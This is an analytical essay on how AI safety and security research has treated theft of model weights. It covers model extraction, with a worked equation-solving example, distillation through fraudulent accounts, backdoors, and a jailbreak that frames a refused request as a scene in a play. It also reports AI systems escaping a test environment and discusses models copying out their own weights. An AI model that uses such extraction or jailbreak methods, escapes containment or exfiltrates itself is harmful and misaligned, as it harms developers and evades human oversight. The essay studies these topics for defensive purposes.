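Robustness has some bearing on theft. RAND's guide leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection, but it includes adversarial training among its measures for SL2 because an attacker may be able to use the model as a way in. An application called MathGPT, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into code, and an attacker got it to produce code that revealed the application's private settings. A model that was harder to trick might have prevented this. But better robustness would help with only a few of the 38 methods, and RAND considers such defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

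### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction is a harder case, because the attacker does it entirely through the model's inputs. Tramèr and colleagues showed how little it takes with logistic regression. The confidence p that the model returns is a fixed function of its weighted sum, so anyone who sees p can work backwards to the sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. The simplified door lock has two inputs and needs three queries:

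| Measurements sent | Confidence returned | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.953 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.047 | −3 |

The first row gives the constant, −1. Subtracting it from the other two sums gives the weights, 4 and −2. None of the three queries is an adversarial example, and the lock answered each as its designers intended, so making it more robust to crafted inputs would not have protected its weights.

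Tramèr and colleagues tested their methods on commercial services, using models they had trained themselves in place of a victim's. They copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also found that when a service returns only labels, without confidence scores, extracting some types of model takes up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still match the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

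*PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting model extraction, notes that a provider may secure a model against physical theft and still leave it open to extraction, because paying customers must be able to query it.

Large language models have far too many weights to recover by solving a simple set of equations. RAND uses "extraction" only for working out the original weights, and "distillation" for training a new model to imitate the original's answers. Tramèr and colleagues' definition of extraction covers both. The experts RAND interviewed described recovering a large model's weights as anything from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have recovered one part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary access.

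The American companies targeted by distillation say it is already happening on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a single customer. In 2024, RAND had recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns across all users as well as within each account, in case an attacker used many fake accounts.

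The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September 2026, three US agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including those three. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. These accusations come from a competitor and its government, but Anthropic's gives unusually specific numbers.

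Extraction doesn't require the attacker to have Claude's weights. The attacker trains a separate model, which may be good at many of the same tasks but still make mistakes that Claude wouldn't. A stolen copy of the weights has the same robust accuracy as the original, while an imitation's may differ. Neither theft nor extraction changes the original's score, because copying the weights and answering queries both leave the weights as they were.

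### Intruders with other plans

An intruder who plants a backdoor changes the model but, unlike a thief, may take nothing. The intrusion is a lab compromise, and the backdoor is an attack on the model's integrity. A developer could detect altered weights by regularly comparing them with a protected reference copy. This wouldn't work if the intruder had altered the training photographs instead, because the reference copy would contain the backdoor too.

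In this case the weights do change, so a robustness test could in principle give a different result. It probably won't, because a test that allows each pixel to change slightly will not include images of a visitor wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The agendas' research on detecting backdoors is useful here, but keeping the intruder out requires ordinary computer security.

An AI system can also be the intruder. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company.

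A thief may also use a stolen copy to attack the original. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud, which criminals could study to find out which frauds it misses. This seems to contradict the claim that theft leaves robustness unchanged, because the fraudsters will do better after the theft than before.

Suppose attackers who can only send queries to a face recogniser can reduce its accuracy to 75%, while attackers who have its weights can reduce it to 35%. A careful tester assumes the attacker has the weights and reports 35%, which is lower than the accuracy the company will see under attack until the weights are stolen, and correct afterwards. A less careful tester assumes the attacker can only send queries and reports 75%. This figure is badly misleading after the theft, but repeating the test will still produce it. The theft changes which result the company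 should rely on, but neither test can detect that it has happened.

### Employees and open weights

The company has given a dishonest employee an account and perhaps a reason to open the weights, so only what they do with that access is unauthorised. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and SL2 doesn't protect against them. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some experts wanted to reduce the number of people with any access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

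Restricting access would also make some safety research harder. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives its users full access to the weights and so doesn't meet the SL3 requirements. A company that took RAND's advice would have to rebuild these tools or move the researchers to an isolated network.

Employees also know things worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's approach from weights to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Someone can pass on such an insight in a short conversation or pick it up from a screen, so an attacker can compromise a lab without taking its weights, and limiting outgoing data does little to help. The report mainly recommends dividing up the knowledge so that fewer people and systems hold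 a complete insight. At the highest levels, this could involve isolated buildings and travel restrictions.

If a developer releases a model's weights openly, nobody needs to steal them. RAND excludes such models from its guide because protecting particular copies no longer has any value. The developer can still suffer a lab compromise, in which an intruder takes its next, unreleased model or replaces the public file with one that contains a backdoor. Robustness tests also remain useful, and the assumption that attackers know the weights is true for these models.

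A model's robust accuracy is the same whether its developer keeps it secret, loses it to a thief or puts it on a public website, although these situations differ greatly in who can use the model and for what.

### From target to tool

Theft also spans two categories that Amodei and colleagues separated, "security" (attacks on a legitimate AI system) and "abuse" (attacks with a system the attacker controls). It starts as an attack on a legitimate system and leaves the attacker in control of a copy. In their example of abuse, a criminal trains the "smart hacker" rather than stealing it.

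Suppose instead that a security company has trained the smart hacker to find weaknesses in its clients' websites, and a criminal steals it. Copying the weights is an attack on a legitimate system, though it doesn't involve fooling the model. When the criminal then uses the copy against a website's owner, that is abuse. Neither category names the theft that leads from the attack to the abuse.

This matters because many of the usual measures against abuse work only while the developer controls the model. The developer can monitor what customers ask, block dangerous requests and suspend accounts, but it can do none of this to a thief who runs the model on their own computers. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. A company that did excellent work on both robustness and abuse could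 still lose most of the benefit if someone stole the file, which takes 27 minutes to copy.

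## Definitions of security that include theft

In the same years as the technical agendas, security researchers, software companies, policy researchers and two employees of a grantmaking foundation wrote several documents that did name theft as a security problem. Many of these documents used "stealing" to mean model extraction, though, and fewer discussed someone taking the weights from a server.

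### Security researchers

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a broad survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, came out in 2016, five months after *Concrete Problems*. It sorts attacks by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. It applies confidentiality to the model as well as its training data, because a model's structure and parameters "may be highly valuable intellectual property", for example when the model is used in financial markets. The scheme therefore covers the theft of the office's face recogniser, which the 2010 taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues made for spam filters did not cover.

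Papernot and colleagues also considered how an attacker might get a model's parameters. The attacker could query the model, as Tramèr and colleagues had done, or take apart a phone app, since companies train models in data centres and then install compressed versions on customers' phones. But during training, Papernot and colleagues write, a model's confidentiality depends on who can access the computers that hold it. They call this "a traditional access control problem" and leave it out of their survey.

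They deal with that problem in two sentences. Their discussion of poisoning, just before it, takes up more than a page and includes a theorem. If an attacker can alter a fraction β of the training data, no learning method can guarantee an error rate of ε unless

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, the attacker must control less than 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, of the data. Nobody had a comparable theory of copying a file from a badly protected server, which may be one reason academic researchers wrote so little about it.

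The survey also leaves out trusted computing platforms, which use special hardware to protect code and data during computation. For AI safety, it refers readers to *Concrete Problems*, which had cited another paper by Papernot for security. Someone who followed both references would have learned about accidents, adversarial examples, poisoning and extraction, but not how to keep intruders from accessing a model's weights.

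In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture at a security workshop, Ian Goodfellow (2018) described attacks on each stage of machine learning, from training to use, and included theft among them. Attackers can poison the training data, or study the learned parameters to recover secrets such as social security numbers. They can also send inputs to the model and train their own copy on its outputs, which he calls "model theft". The copy may then help them recover private data or make better adversarial examples.

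All this is on one slide, which Goodfellow used to explain that adversarial examples, the subject of most of the lecture, are a separate problem. Like the eyeglasses experiment, the slide doesn't cover how an attacker gets the model's parameters. Still, a leading robustness researcher was telling security specialists in 2018 that theft was one of the problems they should consider.

### Lists for software companies

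Microsoft published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), in which Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard list 17 ways machine learning can fail. Eleven are intentional failures, which an attacker causes, such as poisoning, adversarial examples and model stealing. The other six are unintended and include reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift, all of which *Concrete Problems* had discussed.

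The list therefore covers both theft and the accidents of a safety agenda, which shows that the two could easily go together. But "model stealing" again means recovering a model through carefully chosen queries. The entry closest to an ordinary break-in covers attackers who exploit bugs in the conventional software that a machine-learning system depends on.

Kumar and another group of colleagues then interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Twenty-five of the organisations said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Asked which attack would hurt them most, they most often named poisoning, followed by model stealing. A company that has paid to build a model has reason to worry about copying, whether or not it cares about AI safety.

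In October 2020 Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations released the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do inside ordinary computer networks. Its columns are the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. The column for "exfiltration", the security term for getting data out of a network, includes both stealing a model through queries and taking model files that someone has stored insecurely.

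One of the matrix's case studies is about Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to the police. Clearview had misconfigured its source code repository, so outsiders could register an account and get the code, along with passwords and keys to the company's cloud storage, without having to fool the face recogniser. The matrix covered both kinds of threat because it was built from the stages of an intrusion, with attacks specific to machine learning added afterwards. Researchers who start from the model tend to list only what someone can do to its inputs, outputs and training data.

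### Policy researchers and a foundation

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), by 26 authors from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions, is mainly about what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI. Its summary of the vulnerabilities of AI systems themselves mentions adversarial examples and data poisoning, as the technical agendas do.

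*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers theft in only a small part of its roughly 100 pages. One of its scenarios for digital attacks is the extraction of a company's model through queries. Its suggestions for research include the question of whether designers could build features into AI chips that prevent copying or restrict access. This is a research problem on protecting models from theft, which *Concrete Problems* doesn't contain.

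Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, made theft a central concern in a 2019 post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states and others to mount increasingly sophisticated attacks to steal technology from leading AI projects. They feared that malicious or careless people might then be the first to use very advanced AI. Theft could also intensify a race between developers, leaving them less time for alignment research and for checking how robust their systems were.

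Zabel and Muehlhauser's post argued for treating theft as an AI safety problem by connecting a stolen model to the accidents that safety researchers were trying to prevent. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many people interested in AI safety read. The post was career advice, so it encouraged readers to learn security skills and take jobs at organisations that would need them. It did not list experiments for a doctoral student in machine learning to run.

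*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommends ten mechanisms to help AI developers make claims about their work that other people can check. One is secure hardware for machine learning, including enclaves, which are parts of a chip that keep code and data hidden from the rest of the computer. An enclave could make it harder for an intruder to copy a model's weights, but the proposal was mainly meant to let developers prove things about their systems, such as that they were protecting users' data as promised.

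### Theft in recent reports

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, explains that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and attract would-be thieves ranging from amateur hackers to states. Thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage a developer to be careful.

The passage is a four-paragraph box in the chapter on open-weight models, in a report of about 150 pages. Bengio and colleagues put it there because a stolen model poses much the same risks as one that anyone can download. Their chapter on risks has three main categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), none about attacks on AI developers.

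They found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though intruders had broken into leading AI companies in other ways, such as through Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted one certain leak and perhaps a second, which doesn't necessarily conflict with this finding. Both models reached the public through outsiders to whom the developer had given access, so whether they were stolen depends on the definition of theft.

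The report's glossary also counts leaks of a model's source code as a security matter. Taken literally, this example covers the less valuable part of a model, since a thief with the code but not the weights still has to train the model. The passage on theft shows that Bengio and colleagues are also concerned about weights.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. It treats theft as one way people could come to misuse dangerous capabilities, so it groups protecting a model's weights with monitoring customers and restricting their access. This addresses the gap that *Concrete Problems* left between "security" and "abuse" by treating the theft of a model as a step towards abusing it.

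The same paper also recommends security measures against the AI system itself. If training produces a model with the wrong goals, monitoring and access control could still limit the harm. Russell and colleagues similarly proposed running a dangerous system in a container in 2015, but unlike Shah, Irpan and colleagues, they did not discuss human thieves.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which leaves server security to other guides, adds "misuse enablement" to the aims an attacker may have when a model generates text or images. This means getting around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's use. It describes a person who only wants forbidden answers better than the traditional aims do, since that person may not want to break the system, shut it down or learn its secrets.

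### How experts rank the problems

Recent lists of research priorities give theft much more space than the early agendas did. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 rated at least one area.

The survey puts jailbreaks, poisoning and adversarial examples under "Robustness". It has separate categories called "Cybersecurity for AI models", which includes protecting weights, and "Hardware and infrastructure security for AI", which includes data centres. Most of the attacks that *Concrete Problems* listed under security are therefore under "Robustness", and "security" now refers largely to what the earlier agenda left out. The division isn't completely tidy, since defending against poisoning is part of robustness but detecting poisoned data is part of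 cybersecurity.

The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. An area is important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. It is tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Work on theft and break-ins scored high on the first measure and much lower on the second:

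| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control for weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Securing suppliers and software development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Storing and encrypting weights safely | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Protected hardware for running models | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |

O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas by multiplying their scores for importance and tractability. The top area, predicting which abilities will appear as models grow, scored 5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, for a product of 21.25. Access control was rated nearly as important, but its product was much lower because the experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

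This is a plausible result for security engineering, because a small grant can pay for a new test of a model's abilities but not for rebuilding a data centre. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes for such work, lasting two to five years. Protection against theft will come fairly low in a ranking designed for small grants, even if everyone considers it vital. The exact scores don't mean much, since only four to seven people rated each area in the table.

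A year later, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. None of the top ten is specifically about adversarial examples or poisoned training data, the subjects of most of the security references in *Concrete Problems*.

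The people Gekker and colleagues consulted also ranked priorities by cost-effectiveness. The top six include both a shared library of security guidance and standards for hiring people to test a company's defences, but no hardware for protecting weights. This agrees with the 2025 survey, which described such protection as important but expensive.

Gekker and two co-authors have a financial interest in the paper's results. They work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI developers' security, and the paper recommends more testing and auditing. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. The paper also prioritizes common terminology for the field, which would not obviously benefit any company.

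### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has different security rules for different kinds of AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This is very close to the definition of security in the 2015 research priorities. The article mentions poisoned training data, tampered components and adversarial examples.

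It also mentions "confidentiality attacks" without explaining the term, which could include model extraction and perhaps theft of the weights. But the rest of the passage is about changing what a system does, and the article's title groups cybersecurity with accuracy and robustness.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The article has only one line on cybersecurity, but recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is more specific. It mentions model theft, unauthorised releases and accidental leaks, and suggests protecting weights, algorithms, servers and data. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves.

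The division between the two articles is sensible. If someone steals a program for ranking job applicants, the main victim is usually the company that made it. Applicants are in more danger from someone who tampers with the program, because they could lose a job. A stolen general-purpose model might help whoever has it attack people who have never dealt with the developer, so the public has a stronger interest in how well the developer guards it.

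California's SB 53 addresses theft more directly. Its rule on protecting unreleased weights covers "internal or external parties", so a developer must plan for insiders as well as outside hackers. The rule applies both to an intruder who plants a backdoor in the weights and to an employee who sells a copy.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers a theft before anyone has been hurt would not have to report it under that heading, even though a warning might be most useful then. Still, the law treats a theft that leads to death or injury as a safety incident, which it would not have been under the definition of accidents in *Concrete Problems*.

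### Drawing the line by intent

Two papers discussed earlier for their general terms, assets and security aims also try to distinguish safety from security. Lin and colleagues do so by intent, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks. To explain why the difference matters, they compare two ways of checking whether a message has changed in transit.

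Their comparison also works for the simplified door lock, whose three learned numbers are 4, −2 and −1. These add up to 1, so the company could store 1 as a checksum. If a faulty disk changes the 4 to a 5, the numbers add up to 2, and the mismatch reveals the error. An intruder who makes the same change can hide it by replacing the stored checksum with 2. To stop the intruder, the company needs a message authentication code, which a computer calculates from the numbers and a secret key. Without the key, the intruder can't work out the new code.

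Neither check would detect theft, because a copy of the three numbers has the right checksum and the right code. Encryption, which Lin and colleagues mention in the same example, would make the copied file useless to a thief without the key. Their definition of security includes this kind of protection, but the paper they cite for research on preventing model theft is the one by Tramèr and colleagues on copying through queries.

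Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what each protects. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious people. Theft clearly fits this definition of a security problem, but it gets little space in their paper. In the main text, their examples of confidential information are training data, users' conversations and the hidden instructions that developers give to chatbots. They mention weights there as something to protect from unauthorised changes. They bring up keeping weights secret in an appendix, where they explain that weights may have commercial or military value.

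They also warn that "safety" and "security" are hard to translate. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Negotiators could therefore sign an agreement on "AI safety" with different ideas of whether it covers protection against attackers.

Jailbreaks show that intent is sometimes hard to establish. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to open a certain kind of lock, but gives the explanation when asked for it as a scene in a play. A burglar, a playwright and a student all send that prompt and get the same answer. The burglar wants to get around the refusal, the playwright is writing a play and doesn't know that the chatbot normally refuses, and the student is curious whether the trick works.

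For Lin and colleagues, the burglar is a security problem, because he deliberately gets past the chatbot's restrictions to do harm. The playwright is a safety problem, because he is using the chatbot normally. The student could be either. She got around the restriction on purpose, and they count people with "unauthorized objectives" as adversaries. But she didn't mean any harm, and they also class failures during foreseeable, non-hostile use as safety problems.

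Qi and colleagues note that casual users sometimes give AI systems adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting offensive messages in 2016. The developer usually can't tell what a user intends, since it sees the prompt but not the reason for it, so a filter that blocks a burglar's prompt will also block the same prompt from a student or a playwright.

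Elsewhere in their paper, Qi and colleagues handle the case better. They argue that getting past a chatbot's restriction is a security failure even if the answer is harmless, because the restriction is a part of the system that ought to work. The same weakness could be much more serious in a more capable model. This is their reply to critics of jailbreak research, who often object that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be useful. On Qi and colleagues' view, the student has found a security problem, whatever her reasons.

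Defining security by intent also gives an odd result for some leaks. If a researcher puts a model's weights on a public server by mistake, nobody has attacked the company, so the leak would count as a safety problem under Lin and colleagues' definition. The AI Act's recital puts accidental leaks under cybersecurity, which makes more sense because the precautions against them, such as limiting who can copy the weights, are much the same as those against theft.

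A model copying its own weights to an outside computer is even harder to classify by intent, because people disagree about whether a model can intend anything. O'Brien and colleagues avoid the question by putting protection against both this copying and theft by humans under cybersecurity.

SB 53's rule about weights applies when someone moves or changes unreleased weights without authorisation, whatever their motive, so it covers a spy, a careless researcher and a curious stranger who finds the file. Authorisation is less useful for classifying jailbreaks, because a developer can't list in advance every question a chatbot should refuse, as it can list the employees allowed to copy the weights.

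## Did the meaning of the word keep theft out of view?

In the agendas from 2015 to 2021, "security" mostly means protection against manipulation, and there is almost nothing about theft. It is tempting to connect the two facts and conclude that researchers overlooked stolen weights because their word for attacks meant something else. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The agendas used "security" for defending models against manipulation.
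2. Later researchers, teachers and funders took their list of problems from the agendas.
3. Theft was nearly absent from that list.
4. The narrow use of the word caused the absence.
5. The absence delayed work on protecting weights.

Someone who considers each of the five premises 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the argument can sound convincing at every step and still probably be wrong.

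The agendas show what "security" meant and how much they contained about theft. *Concrete Problems* fits the argument best, since all six of its references on security are about misleading a model. The 2015 priorities fit less well, because they define security as preventing manipulation but then discuss Heartbleed and cyberattacks between states. *Unsolved Problems* has one sentence about systems unsuitable for proliferation. So the premises about the word's meaning and the absence of theft mostly hold. The other three premises, about influence and causes, are much harder to establish.

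### How later work reused the lists

The clearest case of one agenda inheriting from another is "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), which shares two authors with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). The 2021 paper describes itself as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems".

Two long surveys from 2024 then reused the categories. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is about AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Its safety chapter introduces the field with the cleaning robot from 2016 and the four problems from 2021. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews research relevant to AI2050, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's $125 million programme to support researchers. One of the programme's ten problems covers robustness and "safety and security". Leech and colleagues divide the main approaches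 to that problem into systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment, which are the four headings of the 2021 agenda.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the protection of private models as one reason to care about cybersecurity, but two later summaries left this reason out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* illustrates systemic safety with "cybersecurity threats heightened by AI", which covers only the help that AI gives attackers. Leech and colleagues write that traditional software security could help ensure that AI systems run in secure environments, but they don't mention there that somebody might steal the system.

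This usually happens to a single sentence when someone summarises a whole paper in a paragraph, but it suggests that a brief mention in an agenda is a poor way to pass on a problem.

Teaching materials are weaker evidence, partly because some come from Hendrycks himself, and an author reusing his own headings doesn't show that anyone else adopted them. The contents list on his textbook's *Print edition* page has sections on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety. He also recorded lectures for a related course. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* mentions information security as an industry that, like AI safety, has to contend with powerful adversaries. Computer security is again treated as a source of lessons for AI safety rather than as part of its work.

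The narrow meaning also appears in at least one course that doesn't obviously draw on the agendas. In *AI Safety Part I*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Stamos defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "adversarial attack and exploitation". That could include theft, but he describes the core concern as outsiders manipulating a model's behaviour, for example with jailbreaks. Stamos used to be Facebook's chief security officer, so he certainly knows about the risk of theft. He may have chosen the attacks his students were most likely to have heard of.

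Other teachers did include theft. BlueDot's *Defence in Depth*, a unit of an online AI safety course, lists a reading on securing model weights and an optional one called "Lock Down the Labs", alongside introductions to interpretability. *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an interview on Filan's podcast (2024), covers removing a model's safety training, protecting weights against hackers and the danger of a model copying itself out, all under the heading "AI security".

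Later writers adopted the agendas' categories, and two of them omitted the little that the 2021 agenda contained about theft. But the categories didn't stop people from adding theft once they considered it important. The evidence about funders is particularly thin, because it comes from one programme, AI2050, whose own description of the problem includes the word "security" without restricting it to manipulation.

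### The same omission with different vocabulary

If the narrow meaning of "security" kept theft out of view, documents that used other words should have been more likely to discuss it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a useful test because its chapter on malicious uses, by Mikel Rodriguez and four co-authors, uses "malicious abuse" for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as evading or poisoning them. *Concrete Problems* called those attacks "security" and used "abuse" for attacks carried out with AI.

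In their chapter, Rodriguez and his co-authors have a heading on "data and model exfiltration attacks". That wording could cover a thief who copies weights from a server, but all their examples work through the model's answers. An attacker might work out whether a certain patient's records were in the training data of a medical assistant, or extract a model through its public interface. They come closest to ordinary break-ins when they recommend that developers test both the model and the whole infrastructure on which it is built and run.

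This is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument about wording were right. The vocabulary had changed and the heading was broad enough to include theft, but the examples were still the ones familiar from machine learning research. The 2015 priorities follow much the same pattern. They discuss Heartbleed, a bug that leaked secrets from servers, so the word "security" is unlikely to be what kept stolen AI out of the document.

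*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) uses "security" in yet another sense, to mean the digital, physical and political security of people, organisations and states. The report examines how criminals and governments might acquire dangerous AI. Theft is an obvious way to do so, and the report includes it. Whether authors considered theft seems to depend more on the question they were asking than on how they defined security.

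### What Amodei and Steinhardt signed in 2018

Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and, within two years, were among the 26 people who wrote the 2018 report, which treated attackers very differently.

*Concrete Problems* has only its one line on security. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues warned that a successful attack on an AI system can give the attacker its trained model. They also doubted that withholding code would be enough to prevent misuse, because well-resourced attackers can obtain it through espionage. They suggested research on a chip that wouldn't let anyone copy a trained model off it unless the original was deleted first. They also suggested tamper-proof hardware, so that someone who stole a machine couldn't duplicate the AI on it.

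The two signatures are limited evidence, because the report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Steinhardt fourteenth and Amodei last, and acknowledges many disagreements among them. The report also grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, eight months after *Concrete Problems*, so the two men may have learned about the problem in the meantime.

That can't explain the 2021 agenda, though. Steinhardt had evidently met the idea of hardware against copying by then, because three years before co-writing *Unsolved Problems* he signed the report by Brundage and colleagues that proposed it. *Unsolved Problems* still has no such proposal. The most important difference between the two documents was probably their intended readers. Brundage and colleagues addressed policymakers as well as researchers, while Hendrycks and colleagues expected mostly technical readers from machine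 learning. This is an inference from what Steinhardt signed, since none of these documents explains why he or his co-authors left anything out.

### A declared scope and a particular reader

The simplest alternative explanation is that theft was outside the stated subject. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) says at the beginning that it is about accidents, and theft is not an accident in the paper's sense. On this account, leaving theft out was not a fault.

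Brundage and colleagues drew the same boundary, describing AI safety research in general as being about unintended harm and their own subject as intentional harm. If people understood safety that way, theft was outside the field however they defined security. Its exclusion may have had more to do with the meaning of "safety" than the meaning of "security".

If an agenda's declared scope explains why it left out theft, then agendas that cover attackers should also cover theft. The 2015 priorities covered attackers and still left out theft. *Unsolved Problems* treated adversaries as a central part of safety but mentioned theft in only one sentence. Declared scope therefore explains the omission in *Concrete Problems* very well, but it explains little about the other agendas.

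A stronger explanation is that the agendas were written for people who train models. Leech and colleagues explain that machine-learning research often works as a competition. Everyone tries the same fixed task, and a hidden test set shows whose method works best. *Concrete Problems* was written to suit such researchers. One experiment it proposes is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech. A doctoral student could start right away and would know at the end whether it had worked.

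Theft is harder to study as a machine learning problem, because copying the weights leaves every test score unchanged and a new loss function can't fix a stolen password. Academic rewards also favor other work. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that academics had strong incentives to work on the hardest research problems, such as adversarial examples and mathematical guarantees about a system's properties. Getting employees to stop keeping weights on their laptops may be more useful, but it wouldn't count as doctoral research.

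If readership explains why some agendas contain little about theft, agendas for machine-learning researchers would include only the parts of the problem that machine learning can help with. The 2021 agenda does almost exactly this, with its proposals for detecting intruders and suspicious network traffic. Documents for other readers would contain more about theft, and both the 2018 report and Microsoft's lists for software companies do.

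The earliest agenda is again the exception. Russell and colleagues described their research as necessarily interdisciplinary and listed computer security among the fields it would draw on. Some of their readers knew how to protect a server, and they recommended work on making software harder to exploit. The meaning of "security" therefore can't explain why they didn't mention stolen models.

### Whether there was anything to steal

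One possible reason is that there was little point in stealing a model in 2015, because machine-learning researchers published much of their work. According to Brundage and colleagues, papers included anything from a rough outline of a method to the source code, and people who held results back usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance to avoid being beaten to a discovery.

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) warned that advanced attackers would hack AI developers. Some people still considered espionage a minor concern, and one reader replied that very little of the research that makes AI more capable spreads between researchers that way. This may have been right about research ideas, but it offers little reassurance about model weights, which a company can keep private after publishing the ideas behind them. Successful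 espionage also tends to go undetected, so the true proportion is hard to know.

OpenAI's releases offer a way, in principle, to test this explanation. In February 2019 the company announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version until November because it feared misuse. In 2020 it let customers use GPT-3 through an online interface but kept the weights private. If theft was missing from the agendas because leading models were public, people should have begun to discuss it around then.

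Models did become private and expensive, and therefore worth stealing, as this explanation requires. Leech and colleagues could chart the factors that led to GPT-2, but they write that AI development has since "gone dark". Companies replaced fairly complete papers with technical notes that may not even reveal the number of weights. Leech and colleagues also put the computing cost of a single training run at sometimes more than $10 million.

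The dates of the discussions are less clear. The EA Forum's *Information security* page recommends three readings, one from June 2019 and two from May and June 2022. The 2019 item, the post by Zabel and Muehlhauser, came out four months after the announcement of GPT-2, which looks like support. But the list has nothing from 2020 or 2021, when GPT-3 should have had the greatest effect. Three items are too few to establish a trend either way.

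The 2018 report also discussed theft, a year before GPT-2. This counts only slightly against the explanation, because the report set out to cover technologies that were plausible within five years and could anticipate models worth stealing. *Unsolved Problems* is better evidence for the explanation. It was the only agenda published after GPT-3's release and the only one to mention systems that should stay private. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss GPT-3's unexpected ability to do arithmetic in the same paper, but they don't connect GPT-3 with the sentence about private systems, so the link is a reasonable guess.

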